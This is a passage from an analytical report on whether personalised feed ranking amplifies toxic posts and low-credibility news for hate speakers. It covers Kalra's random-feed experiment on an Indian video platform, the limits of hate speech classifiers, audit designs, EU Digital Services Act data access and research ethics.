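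A similar experiment on Bluesky covered the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. Northwestern University (2026) reports that engagement ranking amplified toxic political posts and increased moral outrage, while a more varied feed reduced exposure to toxic posts without making the platform less enjoyable.

### Hate speakers in these studies

None of these studies reports results for hate speakers, and most had too few participants to study them separately. If 1 percent of participants had posted hate speech, Gauthier and colleagues would have recorded the feeds of about eight of them at the start of the experiment. At the same rate, Facebook's data on 208 million users would include about two million hate speakers, but González-Bailón and colleagues analysed aggregated data and compared people by their politics. To measure how ranking affects the news hate speakers see, Meta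 or researchers working with it would have to link records of who posted hate speech to records of what the feed showed them.

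## An experiment in India that replaced personalised feeds with random posts

An experiment in India came closer to studying people who like hateful posts. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) sorted users of a video and image platform by how much abusive content their feeds had contained, then compared what they viewed and shared on personalised and unpersonalised feeds.

### The platform and the random feed

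The platform, which Kalra calls TipTop to hide its identity, resembles TikTok and has about 200 million monthly users. Influencers make most of the posts, and users share a post by sending it to someone on WhatsApp. People rarely follow one another, so the feed depends on what a user has reacted to before and hardly at all on friends. The experiment can therefore help separate the effect of ranking from the effect of users' tastes, but it can't test homophily.

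TipTop describes each user's tastes with a list of numbers learned from past reactions, much as X does. From 10 February 2023, it replaced the lists of 2 million randomly chosen users with random ones close to the average user's, redrawn every day, so their feeds no longer reflected their own histories. Another 6 million users kept the personalised feed as a control group. None of them volunteered or knew about the experiment, because Kalra relied on the consent in TipTop's terms and conditions. The results therefore avoid a weakness of the American experiments, whose volunteers may differ from other users.

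In the trial's registration, *Algorithmic Drivers of Behavior on Social Media*, Kalra (2023) planned to assign feeds by neighbourhood, which would have limited the effect of one user's feed on another's. Kalra instead assigned them by individual, but this effect was probably small because only 1 percent of TipTop's users had random feeds.

The experiment ran until the end of 2023, but the main results cover only the first month and the 231,814 Hindi-language users who had viewed at least 200 posts in December 2022. An earlier draft by Kalra (2024) gave a total of 5 million users. In *The Demand and Supply of Hate*, the economist Rajiv Sethi (2024) writes that a fifth of those 5 million had random feeds, compared with more than 27 percent of the users Kalra analysed. He found this odd because random assignment should make the two fractions nearly equal.

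The 2025 version, with 2 million out of 8 million, raises the expected figure to 25 percent. In a sample this large, chance can't explain the remaining difference, but rounding might, since 2.2 million out of 8.1 million would remove it. More reassuringly, Kalra found that users' characteristics and earlier behaviour did not predict which feed they received (p = 0.51).

The study had not appeared in a journal by April 2026, when Kalra's CV listed it as a working paper under a new title, *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behavior*.

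### Which posts counted as toxic

Kalra is mainly concerned with hatred of India's Muslim minority, but the headline results cover all kinds of toxic posts. A post counted as toxic if Google's Perspective tool scored its Hindi text above 0.2 out of 1. One of Kalra's examples, a story about a Muslim tea seller who supposedly used urine, scored 0.48. A post that called politicians thieves scored 0.36, so it also counted as toxic.

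The threshold is lenient. Kalra checked it against the judgement of Hindi-reading students using the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged posts that are hateful with the share of hateful posts that are flagged. The score was 0.39 out of 1. If the tool caught at least half of the hateful posts, then at most about a third of the posts it flagged were hateful. The host of the website Naked Capitalism, introducing a reprint of Sethi's essay, also doubted the classifier because Google's tools had wrongly flagged the site's articles.

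Kalra chose a threshold of 0.2 to miss fewer hateful posts, although 0.3 had a better F1 score (0.46) and the original plan, *Algorithmic Drivers of Hate Speech on Social Media* (Kalra, 2023), had specified 0.3 for posts translated into English. Random feeds lowered the toxic share of what people viewed by about 9 percent at the 0.2 threshold and about 5 percent at 0.3, but raised it by roughly a tenth at 0.4, where toxic posts were very rare. The main results therefore probably describe mildly abusive posts better than outright hatred.

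Kalra also repeated the analysis for political posts alone, because most toxic political posts attack Muslims. The heaviest viewers of toxic content again had the largest falls in toxic posts viewed and shared. The lightest viewers saw more toxic posts overall, but not more toxic political posts.

### Fewer toxic posts, and less time on the platform

| Average per user in the first month | Personalised feed | Random feed | Change |
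|---|---|---|---|
| Hours on TipTop | 7.1 | 4.6 | −35% |
| Posts viewed | 247 | 211 | −14% |
| Posts shared | 18.4 | 12.0 | −35% |
| Toxic posts viewed | 18.8 | 13.8 | −27% |
| Toxic posts shared | 0.47 | 0.38 | −20% |

Views of toxic posts fell by 27 percent. About half of that fall came from people viewing fewer posts overall, and the other half from toxic posts making up a smaller share of what they viewed.

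Kalra then divided users into five groups by the toxic share of their feeds in December 2022.

| Earlier exposure to toxic posts | Toxic posts viewed, personalised feed | Toxic posts viewed, random feed | Change | Change in all posts viewed | Change in toxic posts shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 9.6 | 12.9 | +35% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Second fifth | 15.0 | 15.8 | +5% | −6% | −9% |
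| Middle fifth | 21.2 | 16.2 | −24% | −17% | −16% |
| Fourth fifth | 28.0 | 18.8 | −33% | −14% | −27% |
| Highest fifth | 37.6 | 19.0 | −49% | −23% | −34% |

The five groups' averages are higher than those for the whole sample, so some less active users seem to be missing from this breakdown.

The Oxford Internet Institute's *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour* (2026), the abstract of a talk by Kalra, attributes the fall in views of toxic posts mainly to lower use by people more interested in such posts. In the 2025 figures, however, lower use accounts for less than half of the fall, even among the fifth of users most interested in toxic posts.

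Personalisation concentrated toxic posts on the users most inclined to view them. With personalised feeds, toxic posts made up 10.8 percent of what the most inclined fifth of users viewed and 5.0 percent of what the least inclined fifth viewed, a gap of 5.8 percentage points. With random feeds, the figures were 7.8 and 6.1 percent, a gap of 1.7 points. Personalisation therefore accounted for about 70 percent of the original gap, and the cause of the rest is unclear. Sethi suggests that heavy viewers searched for toxic posts, but Kalra's count of views leaves out posts found by searching.

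Personalisation had also protected people who avoided toxic posts. Sethi points out that the lightest viewers of toxic posts had chosen not to engage with them, so the platform had shown these users fewer. Switching to random posts would show more abuse to the people who least want to see it.

### Why people used the platform less

Sethi calls the random feed "a very blunt instrument" that no platform would adopt and no regulator would favour. Even the heaviest viewers of toxic posts had feeds that were mostly about other things, which the random posts also replaced. Posts in the random feeds were also less popular, averaging fewer than half as many views as those in the personalised feeds. Use may have fallen partly because the posts were duller, a problem that a feed of popular or recent posts might have avoided.

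Personalisation increases use in different settings. *The Economics of Algorithmic Personalization* reports a trial with 7,750 Indian children learning English on a reading app, in which personalising one section raised use of the whole app by 14 percent. Gauthier and colleagues found that engagement on X rose when people switched from a chronological to a ranked feed.

It is hard to judge how much money TipTop lost. Kalra reports that it lost one rupee in advertising for every 2.5 toxic posts that users no longer saw. But the same paper gives an advertising price of 0.55 rupees per thousand views, and at that price the fall in views implies a loss of one rupee for more than 250 such posts.

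### Sharing toxic posts

People on random feeds viewed 27 percent fewer toxic posts and shared 20 percent fewer. Kalra reports that the chance of sharing a toxic post after seeing one rose by 18 percent. Dividing the average number shared by the average number viewed gives a rise of only about 10 percent, from 2.5 percent in the control group (0.474 shared of 18.8 viewed) to 2.8 percent on random feeds (0.381 of 13.8).

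The two figures differ because Kalra calculated a rate for each person and then averaged the rates, so someone who saw five toxic posts counts as much as someone who saw fifty. Dividing the averages gives more weight to people who saw more of them.

Suppose Ravi sees 40 toxic posts and shares 2 of them (5 percent), and Asha sees 10 and shares 1 (10 percent). The average of their rates is 7.5 percent, but their combined rate is 6 percent, because together they share 3 of 50 posts. On random feeds, Ravi sees 20 and shares 1 (still 5 percent), and Asha sees 5 and shares 1 (now 20 percent). The average of their rates rises by two thirds, to 12.5 percent, while their combined rate rises by a third, to 8 percent.

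The rate at which people share the toxic posts they see can rise without anyone becoming more hateful. Someone who sends one insulting joke a week to a WhatsApp group, however many they see, will share a larger fraction of them when they see fewer. Still, people became more likely to share a toxic post they saw and less likely to share an ordinary one, since they viewed 14 percent fewer posts of all kinds but shared 35 percent fewer.

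The random feeds also allow a fairly clean test of users' taste for toxic posts, because they gave light and heavy viewers a similar mix of posts. By Kalra's figures, the heaviest fifth of viewers shared 2.5 percent of the toxic posts they saw and 3.5 percent of all posts, while the lightest fifth shared 2.6 percent of toxic posts and 7.9 percent of all posts. Heavy viewers were no more likely than light viewers to share a toxic post they saw. They showed a stronger relative preference for toxic posts because they were much less likely to share other posts.

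Kalra also writes that users sought out posts the algorithm did not show them. They did search more, but posts found by searching made up only 0.004 percent of shared posts, so searching explains almost none of the change.

### How much the feed influences sharing

To separate the influence of the feed from taste, Kalra built a mathematical model. TipTop decides what proportion of toxic posts to show each user, aiming to keep that user viewing. The user decides how many posts to view and share, and what proportion of the shared posts will be toxic. In making that last choice, users want to follow their own taste, but they also want to fit in with people like themselves, and they use the feed to judge what those people find acceptable. The result is a compromise:

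*s* = *q*ᶿ*p*¹⁻ᶿ

Here *s* is the toxic proportion of what a person shares, *q* is the toxic proportion of the feed, and *p* is the proportion the person would prefer. The number θ is how strongly the feed influences sharing. If θ is 0, people share according to taste alone, and if it is 1, they share toxic content in the same proportion as the feed shows it. In the model, TipTop's ordinary personalised feed sets *q* equal to *p* because that keeps people viewing longest.

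Kalra estimates θ at 0.16. If the toxic proportion of a person's feed fell by 1 percent, the toxic proportion of what they share would fall by 0.16 percent. Halving the first would lower the second by only about 10 percent. This is consistent with the 20 percent fall in toxic shares when toxic views fell by 27 percent. Those figures are counts, which fell partly because people used TipTop less, whereas the estimate concerns proportions.

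The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.04 to 0.27. A direct comparison of people in the highest fifth gives a larger figure. The toxic proportion of the posts they viewed fell by 28 percent, and the toxic proportion of the posts they shared fell by 10 percent. That is a fall of about 0.37 percent in the proportion shared for each 1 percent fall in the proportion viewed, though the margin of error includes 0.16.

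The model also assumes that tastes are fixed and that people's feeds in December 2022 already matched them. Earlier ranking may have helped form those tastes, just as ranking can influence whom people follow on X. One month of random posts can show that a taste persists, but not how the person acquired it.

### Simulated policies

TipTop was unwilling to test policies that singled out particular users or posts, because it did not want to seem partisan, so Kalra used the model to simulate them. In the simulations, only people with an above-average taste for toxic posts received random posts, mixed in varying proportions with personalised ones.

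When 60 percent of the feed was random, these people shared fewer toxic posts, mainly because toxic posts made up a smaller proportion of what they shared. When 80 percent or more was random, toxic sharing fell further, but mostly because people used the platform less. Kalra concludes that a partly random feed could reduce the spread of toxic posts with less risk of losing users. If people simply mirrored their feeds (θ = 1), toxic sharing would fall more, and it would fall because people changed what they shared rather than because they used the platform less.

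These simulations are probably wrong about how many people would leave, because in the model people view less only when the feed contains more or less toxic content than they like. In the experiment, random posts also replaced the romance, humour or prayers that people had come for.

Sethi proposes showing people fewer toxic posts while leaving the rest of the feed personalised, and thinks Kalra's data and model could be used to simulate this. The experiment that reranked hostile posts on X did something similar, and people with less hostile feeds spent only slightly less time on the platform. Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, cites a 2026 paper by Stray and colleagues on alternative ranking systems that reduced polarisation without reducing engagement. So the large drop in use of TipTop may have come from showing random posts rather than from showing fewer hateful ones.

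### Attitudes and other apps

Kalra surveyed 8,387 of the users, mostly by telephone after the experiment ended. About 40 percent of those called responded. Users who had received random feeds did not differ detectably from the control group in their political attitudes, and the survey was large enough to rule out a difference of 5 percentage points.

This is fairly good evidence that random posts did not change people's general politics. However, the reported questions were about a wealth tax, affirmative action and redistribution to other social groups, and support for a wealth tax does not rule out hatred of Muslims.

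Among people whose earlier feeds had more toxic content, those given random feeds reported spending more time on other video apps than the control group. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06), and Kalra found no such pattern among people with less toxic feeds. Kalra suggests that people with less toxic feeds came to TipTop for "good morning" greetings, which are hard to find elsewhere in a form that suits WhatsApp, while those with more toxic feeds came for politics, which many apps offer.

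Kalra argues from this that regulating one platform may only move the problem to others. That is plausible, but the survey recorded how long people said they spent on other apps, not what they watched there. If they found similar posts there, the 49 percent fall on TipTop overstates how much their overall exposure to toxic content fell.

### From viewers in India to hate speakers on Twitter

The heavy viewers on TipTop are only loosely comparable to the hate speakers in Kim and colleagues' study. Most TipTop users publish nothing, and even people in the highest fifth shared less than one toxic post a month on average. People who write slurs may have much stronger tastes, and a ranking system might respond to those tastes more strongly. Kalra also did not rate the credibility of news, so the experiment cannot show whether personalisation reduced the amount of credible news heavy viewers saw.

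If ranking works for news as it did for toxic posts on TipTop, people who ignore credible news would be shown less of it. Switching personalisation off would restore some of that news, but they might not read or share much of it.

A related experiment on an Indian platform added news instead of removing personalisation. In *Hate Thy Neighbor*, Kalra showed users politically neutral local news stories, and their interactions with polarising posts fell by 3 percent. This suggests that more ordinary news can slightly reduce engagement with hostile content. The local stories may simply have taken up space in the feed, since a report about a village road does not contradict a rumour about Muslims.

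## How to audit a feed for sending low-credibility news to hate speakers

To show that ranking sends low-credibility news to hate speakers in particular, an audit has to find that ranking changes their feeds more than other people's. None of the studies of real feeds made this comparison, but they supply most of the methods for it.

### What to measure

Auditors would first match each hate speaker with a control user of similar age, politics and activity who writes about the same groups without hate. They should not match on likes and replies, because engagement may be why ranking treats hate speakers differently. Controls who had replied to the same hostile posts would probably receive similar feeds, so the audit would miss the effect.

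For each person, the auditors then measure the low-credibility share of news links and the number of credible links. They do this once for the posts by followed accounts and once for the feed. The gap is the hate speakers' average minus the controls' average, and

ranking contribution = (feed gap) − (followed-accounts gap)

Kim and colleagues report shares of 7.3 and 4.0 percent for followed accounts. Nobody has measured the shares for feeds, so the 10 and 5 percent below are invented.

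| Low-credibility share of news links | Hate speakers | Controls | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts by followed accounts | 7.3% | 4.0% | 3.3 points |
| Feed (invented) | 10.0% | 5.0% | 5.0 points |
| Change | +2.7 points | +1.0 point | **1.7 points** |

The ranking contribution is 1.7 points. The other 3.3 points of the feed gap were already present in what the two groups follow.

The effect looks milder when expressed as a ratio. Ranking multiplied the hate speakers' share by 1.37 and the controls' share by 1.25, so the hate speakers' multiplier was about 10 percent larger. If ranking had multiplied both shares by 1.25, the hate speakers would have ended at 9.1 percent and the ranking contribution would still have been 0.8 points. About half of the 1.7 points therefore comes from applying the same multiplier to a higher starting share.

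Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) used both measures to audit X in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*. They used a ratio to describe the feed as a whole and a difference to compare individual accounts. They chose a difference for accounts because it shows how much extra material a person receives, and because an account often sees no toxic posts in its chronological feed on a given day, so a ratio would mean dividing by zero. An audit of hate speakers should report both, because the difference measures the extra exposure and the ratio helps to show whether ranking treats the two groups differently.

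The example subtracts medians because Kim and colleagues published medians, but a real audit should calculate each person's change and average the changes. Duskin and colleagues used each audit account as its own control in this way. Suppose three hate speakers have low-credibility shares of 2, 4 and 12 percent among the accounts they follow, and ranking raises the last person's share to 24 percent and leaves the others unchanged. The median is 4 percent before and after, but the average change is 4 points. If ranking sends a lot of low-credibility news to only a small minority of hate speakers, the median could stay the same.

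### The same shares with different counts

The invented shares of 10 and 5 percent could describe very different feeds. Suppose each person scrolls through 10,000 posts.

| Feed | Hate speaker: low-credibility links | Hate speaker: credible links | Control: low-credibility links | Control: credible links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | 20 | 254 | 20 | 480 |
| Ranked, case A | 4 | 36 | 5 | 95 |
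| Ranked, case B | 30 | 270 | 5 | 95 |

Ranking contributes 1.7 points to the share in both cases. In case B, ranking gives the hate speaker more low-credibility links and the control fewer, which is what people usually mean by sending someone low-credibility news. In case A, ranking removes most links from both feeds, and the hate speaker sees slightly fewer low-credibility links than the control. The hate speaker's problem in case A is the loss of credible news, from 53 percent as many credible links as the control before ranking to 38 percent afterwards.

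These counts are comparable because every feed has the same number of posts. Real people scroll further when they enjoy a feed, so an audit also needs weekly totals. In *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter*, Bandy and Lazovich (2023) found that borderline-abusive posts made up a slightly smaller share of what people saw with ranking than without it. But people with ranking saw more posts overall, and so more abusive posts in total.

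The ranked feed also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, which the chronological feed leaves out. Morosini and colleagues point out that comparing the two feeds therefore measures the whole effect of switching feeds rather than the effect of reordering posts alone. Auditors can separate these effects by calculating the ranking contribution first for the ranked feed's posts from followed accounts and then for all its posts. If the contribution is near zero in the first calculation and 1.7 points in the second, the extra low-credibility news comes from recommended posts by accounts the user doesn't follow.

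### Three designs

| Design | What it isolates | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Donated feeds from real users | What today's ranking adds to the effect of followed accounts | Whether ranking responds to hostile engagement or to something else about these users |
| Paired accounts with the same follows but different engagement | How ranking responds to engagement | Whether real hate speakers engage in that way |
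| Random holdout run by the platform | The causal effect of ranking on real users, including its effect on whom they follow | How far users' own tastes led ranking to treat them as it did |

#### Donated feeds

Volunteers would install a browser extension that saves their ranked and chronological feeds at the same time, as Milli and colleagues' participants did on Twitter. Because both feeds belong to the same person, homophily cannot explain a difference between them. If hate speakers' low-credibility news comes entirely from the accounts they follow, the ranking's contribution should be about zero.

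An audit can show that a feed sends hate speakers more low-credibility news, but not why. Bekavac and Mayer observe that this is true of tests of a system's output in general. Hate speakers may receive more of this news because they reply to hostile posts, because they click on unreliable sites, or because the system groups them with people who do.

Recruitment is the main difficulty, because an ordinary panel would include very few hate speakers. Auditors could invite known hate speakers directly, but those who agreed to share their feeds might be unusually mild or unusually proud of their views.

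#### Paired accounts

Three audit accounts follow the same people, so the followed-accounts gap is zero and the ranking contribution equals the feed gap. The first account then likes or opens hostile posts, the second likes or opens the same number of posts on another topic, such as football, and the third copies the first exactly to show how much feeds vary by chance.

Morosini and colleagues ran a related experiment on X with 1,120 accounts from 5 to 28 November 2024. They wrote descriptions of 14 fictional Americans and gave each description to 80 accounts. For every post, they used the language model GPT-4o to determine whether that person would like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Twenty accounts per description kept the original profile, and three other groups of 20 each had a different age, gender or location. The experiment changed the profile while keeping the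 rules for behaviour the same, whereas an audit of hate speakers would keep the profile fixed and change the engagement.

The audit would also have to stop the paired accounts from following anyone new, or the accounts they follow would soon differ too. A second set of pairs that could follow recommended accounts would then show how ranking changes whom they follow.

Auditing the average user is not enough, as the results on X show. Ranking raised the rate of toxic posts by 39 percent overall and by 80 percent for accounts with left-leaning descriptions, but had no detectable effect for accounts with right-leaning ones. Hate speakers are a much smaller group than either, so their feeds could change greatly without affecting the average.

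Paired accounts still depend on a guess about how hate speakers behave. GPT-4o may react to posts differently from a real person, and Morosini and colleagues' accounts were all new. A better audit would copy the recorded engagement of consenting hate speakers, as the counterfactual bots on YouTube copied real viewing histories.

Platforms also make these accounts hard to run. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025) reports that X let the researchers' accounts follow only 400 people a day, capped them at 5,000 follows until others followed them back, and froze several of them.

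#### A random holdout

A platform can randomly assign a small percentage of users to a chronological feed and keep the rest on the ranked one. Auditors then calculate how ranking changes the feeds of hate speakers and of controls, and subtract the effect on controls from the effect on hate speakers. Random assignment should average out differences in taste or politics between users with and without ranking.

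Twitter has already run an experiment large enough for such an audit. Efstratiou and colleagues describe a study by Twitter staff and academics that covered about 2 million users. If 1 percent of those users had posted hate, the data would include about 20,000 hate speakers. The study found that ranking favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones, but found no evidence that ranking amplified extreme groups. But it compared which politicians and news sources benefited from ranking, not what hate speakers saw.

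A chronological holdout measures the effect of ranking in general, while the filter bubble theory concerns personalisation. To test personalisation, a third group could receive a feed ranked by what the average user is likely to engage with. If hate speakers get more low-credibility news than controls only when the ranking uses their own history, personalisation is responsible. If the gap is just as large under the average user's ranking, personalisation probably isn't. Kalra removed personalisation on TipTop but also replaced popular posts with random ones, so that experiment could not separate the effect of personalisation from the effect of popularity.

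The holdout's weakness is that the platform controls it and could change the ranking during the test, as Meta did in 2020, or choose which results to release. Outside auditors would need a record of every change and a published analysis plan.

### Mistakes in identifying hate speakers

In the first of Kim and colleagues' two collections, 6.1 percent of tweets were hateful. If a classifier caught 90 percent of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the others, then out of 10,000 tweets from that collection it would flag 549 hateful ones and about 470 that were not hateful. Only 54 percent of its flags would be correct.

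If auditors counted every flagged user as a hate speaker, and the wrongly flagged users had the same feeds as controls, the audit would measure a true ranking contribution of 1.7 points as about 0.9.

The problem is far worse on a whole platform, because hate is rarer there than among those tweets, which researchers found by searching for words such as "Jews" and "Muslims". In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had people label 540,000 tweets drawn from everything posted publicly on 21 September 2022. On average across eight languages, 0.29 percent were hateful. At that rate, only about 5 percent of the tweets flagged by the same classifier would be hateful, and the 1.7 points would shrink to less than 0.1, so an audit with a poor classifier could miss the harm a ranking system does.

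*HateDay* (2024) concludes that standard academic datasets substantially overstate how well hate speech classifiers work in practice. *NaijaHate* (2024) attributes this partly to the share of hateful posts, which is 31 percent in test data but 0.16 percent on Nigerian Twitter. Tonneau and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1, which found most of the hate only by wrongly flagging a great many other tweets. Newer models may do better, but human annotators agree only moderately on what counts as hateful.

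The classifiers' mistakes also follow patterns. In Tonneau and colleagues' tests, 38 percent of the tweets in the top 0.5 percent of hate scores were offensive but not hateful. The classifiers also flagged people who quoted hateful words without endorsing them. Some of those people may be arguing with racists, so an audit that counted them as hate speakers could measure how ranking responds to arguments instead of hate speech.

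People who post a lot are also more likely to be falsely labeled. If each harmless post has a 5 percent chance of being wrongly flagged, and the errors are independent, someone with 50 harmless posts has a 92 percent chance of at least one wrong flag.

Auditors can use classifiers to choose which posts annotators read. Tonneau and colleagues found that about half of all hateful tweets were among the 3.2 percent of tweets with the highest classifier scores. Of 100,000 tweets, about 290 would be hateful, and annotators who read the 3,200 with the highest scores would find roughly 145 of them. If they read 3,200 at random, they would find about nine.

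Auditors should also identify hate speakers from posts written before they start recording feeds. Morosini and colleagues warn that inferring a user's politics from engagement is circular, because ranking has already influenced that engagement. Labelling hate speakers has the same problem, since a person may post a slur in response to something the feed showed them. Using earlier posts reduces the problem, and randomly assigning feeds after labelling people removes it from the comparison between feeds.

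### Mistakes and disputes over credible news

Auditors rate sites rather than articles partly because feeds change quickly. Li and Gao note that a source's rating is available when a post is new, before anyone has checked its claim. But an accurate article in a good newspaper then counts as credible even when someone uses it to mislead.

Petrova (2026), in *Scientists demonstrate how reliable news sources are weaponized to spread falsehoods*, describes a study by Pranav Goel of Northeastern University and three co-authors. They identified Twitter users who often shared unreliable sites, then looked for articles from reliable outlets that the same users shared unusually often. Those articles were more likely than others from the same outlets to contain storylines common in misinformation. One was a *Washington Post* report that vaccinated people now made up a majority of COVID deaths. This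 was true largely because most people had been vaccinated, but users shared it as evidence that vaccines did not work.

Hate speakers could use news in the same way, for example by sharing an accurate report of a crime by a Muslim as proof that Muslims are dangerous. Auditors would record more credible links and might conclude that the hate speakers' feeds had improved. To check for this, they could read a sample of the posts and separately count articles that are unusually popular with people who share unreliable sites.

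NewsGuard's ratings are also politically contested. In 2024 Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition regulator, said that NewsGuard "seems to give a free pass" to major left-leaning outlets. The FTC demanded NewsGuard's records in May 2025, and the company sued in February 2026, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. NewsGuard says its criteria are transparent and apolitical, and that outlets across the political spectrum have objected to their scores.

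In April 2026 the FTC (2026) announced action against what it called collusion between the largest advertising agencies. The settlement bars three agencies from directing advertisers' money based on views about a site's accuracy or journalistic standards, unless an advertiser asks them to. The FTC then dropped its demand for records. A judge refused NewsGuard's request for an injunction, and the company appealed. MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses To Block FTC Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026) and Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* report on the appeal hearing in October, where the judges asked what harm NewsGuard had suffered.

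The case is about government power and cannot settle whether the ratings are fair. A constant bias in the ratings matters less than it might seem, because the audit applies the same ratings to the followed accounts and to the feed. But if NewsGuard were too harsh on conservative sites, and ranking sent hate speakers more conservative news of every quality, the audit would show a drop in credibility when only the politics of the news had changed.

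To test whether political bias in the credibility ratings affects the results, auditors can repeat the analysis with ratings from a different organisation, as Bagchi and colleagues did for Facebook. They can also compare conservative low-credibility sites only with credible conservative ones, and do the same on the left. If the ranking's contribution still appears in both checks, it is unlikely to come from political bias in the ratings.

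### Earlier ranking and scarce links

The formula subtracts the whole followed-accounts gap, including any part that earlier ranking created. Suppose 1 of that gap's 3.3 points exists because years of recommendations led hate speakers to follow unreliable accounts. Ranking's total contribution would be 2.7 points, but the formula would give 1.7. If recommendations had instead led hate speakers to good newspapers, 1.7 would be too high. Measuring ranking's total contribution fully would require a holdout that starts when people join the platform and lasts for years.

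Another difficulty is that few posts link to news. In Kim and colleagues' data, 3.4 percent of the posts by followed accounts linked to a rated site. In Duskin and colleagues' ranked feeds, only 1.2 percent of tweets for left-leaning accounts linked to any site, compared with 2.1 percent for right-leaning accounts and 6.1 percent for neutral ones.

With so few links, one person's share is mostly noise. If the true share is 10 percent and the auditors record 10 links, the result will typically be off by about 9 points. With 100 links it will be off by about 3. The number of people needed in each group, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a ranking contribution of *R* points, is roughly

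*n* = 7.85 × (*V*₁ + *V*₂)/*R*²

where *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the variances of the individual changes among hate speakers and controls. Suppose the true effect of ranking varies between people with a standard deviation of 5 points. Detecting 1.7 points would then take about 170 people per group with 100 links each, or about 510 with 10 links each. At 3.4 links per 100 posts, 100 links means recording some 2,900 posts per person. If ranking removes nine tenths of links, it means 29,000.

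An audit that drops people who see almost no news may leave out the people most affected. Percentages based on so few links mean little, but auditors can instead count links per 1,000 posts, which works even when the count is zero. This count still misses rumours posted without a link, which auditors would have to identify from the text.

### Ethics

An audit has to compile a list of people who have posted hate, and that list could expose the people on it to harassment or the loss of a job. If auditors relied on the classifier that is right 54 percent of the time, nearly half the people on the list would not belong there. Classifiers also tend to wrongly flag members of marginalised groups more often than other people, so some of those listed by mistake could be targets of hate who had quoted the abuse they received.

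Kim and colleagues acknowledged that calling people hate speakers might alienate them. Keeping the data private protected those people but prevented others from checking the results. A compromise would be to let other researchers run the analysis on a secure computer that releases only group totals. Auditors should also store names separately from labels and delete the link between them when the work ends.

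Consent is difficult because few people would join a study of hate speakers, and those who did might behave better during it. Auditors could recruit a broad panel and say openly that they will analyse offensive posts as well as news, without telling individuals how they were classified. They also need a rule for handling threats, because anyone who reads thousands of hateful posts may find some. Tonneau and colleagues found tweets calling for mass violence that were still online five months later.

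The concern with audit accounts is that imitating a hate speaker could harm other users. Morosini and colleagues' accounts never posted, and the researchers write that letting such accounts post would require much more careful ethical review. Even likes do some harm, because 100 accounts that each like ten hostile posts a day add 30,000 likes in a month, which could help the posts reach real people.

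Morosini and colleagues suggest that platforms could run artificial users in a closed copy of the system. An audit account could post slurs there without any real person seeing them. Outsiders would have to trust that the copy matched the real feed, so auditors should check that accounts that only read posts receive similar feeds in the copy and on the real platform.

A holdout involves no imitation, but it usually means experimenting on people without their consent. Assigning them to a chronological feed seems acceptable where the platform already offers one, but sending a random group extra low-credibility news to see whether they post more hate would be unacceptable.

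### Results that would show routing or clear the system

The evidence would show that ranking routes low-credibility news to hate speakers if all of the following held:

- The ranking contribution to the low-credibility share is clearly above zero, and the ratio is higher for hate speakers than for controls.
- Ranking raises the number of low-credibility links per 1,000 posts for hate speakers relative to controls, as in case B.
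- An account that engages with hostile posts receives more of these links than a twin with the same follows that engages equally often with other posts.
- The difference disappears, or nearly so, when the platform stops using people's own histories.
- The results hold when people have confirmed the hate labels and when auditors use a second set of credibility ratings.

If the low-credibility share rises but the number of low-credibility links does not, as in case A, ranking is filtering out credible news, and removing low-credibility links would not help. If ranking multiplies everyone's low-credibility share by the same factor, it amplifies such news for all users, not just hate speakers.

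Finding no difference isn't enough to clear the system, because a small audit with a poor classifier would usually miss one. The auditors should decide beforehand what difference is too small to matter, for instance half a percentage point. The system then passes if the whole margin of error around the ranking contribution lies between −0.5 and 0.5 points, and if hate speakers don't lose a larger share of their credible links than controls do. A result of 0.1 points would meet the first condition if its margin ran from −0.2 to 0.4, but would be inconclusive if it ran from −2 to 2.2.

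Under the earlier assumptions, with 100 links per person, an audit this precise would need about 2,200 people in each group. If 1 percent of users have posted hate, finding that many hate speakers by open recruitment would take about 220,000 volunteers, so in practice only a platform could supply the data. Even with that data, a pass would apply only to the ranking system in use during the audit. It would cover ranking's effect on whom people follow only if the holdout had lasted long enough for their follows to change.

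## Access to the data: law, research rights and published code

An audit precise enough to show that a feed is not to blame needs records that platforms normally keep private. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 gives regulators and some researchers a legal way to get them. Peers (2026), an overview by a law professor, explains that the Act's strictest rules apply to platforms that about 10 percent of the EU's population, or 45 million people, visit each month. X, TikTok, Facebook, Instagram and YouTube all exceed that threshold.

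| Who could run an audit | Legal basis | What they could use | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform | None needed | All its records, and new experiments | It decides what to publish |
| European Commission | Articles 40, 69 and 72 | Internal documents, data and explanations of algorithms | It chooses its own cases and keeps its test methods secret |
| Auditors the platform hires | Article 37 | Data they need to check compliance | The platform pays them |
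| Vetted researchers | Article 40(4) | Existing records of what users saw and did | They cannot order an experiment |
| Other eligible researchers | Article 40(12) | Public posts and visible lists of followed accounts | These show potential exposure only |
| Anyone with volunteers or audit accounts | None | Feeds recorded from outside | Hate speakers are hard to recruit and to imitate |

Of the independent outsiders on this list, only vetted researchers have a legal claim to enough of the platform's feed records for the audit. They would still need the platform's cooperation to run a new random holdout.

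### Disclosure and a feed without profiling

Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. A platform might write that it considers which posts a user has liked and replied to. Users would learn something from that, but an auditor could not tell from it whether replying to hostile posts brings a person more links to low-credibility sources.

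Article 38 is more useful because it requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each feed that does not rely on profiling. Auditors can record this version as a baseline, but it differs between platforms. X offers a feed of posts from followed accounts, while TikTok shows videos that are popular locally and worldwide. TikTok's version is closer to the average-user ranking that would isolate personalisation, because switching feeds on X also removes posts by strangers.

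Users choose for themselves whether to switch, so this option is no substitute for random assignment.

### Low-credibility news as a systemic risk

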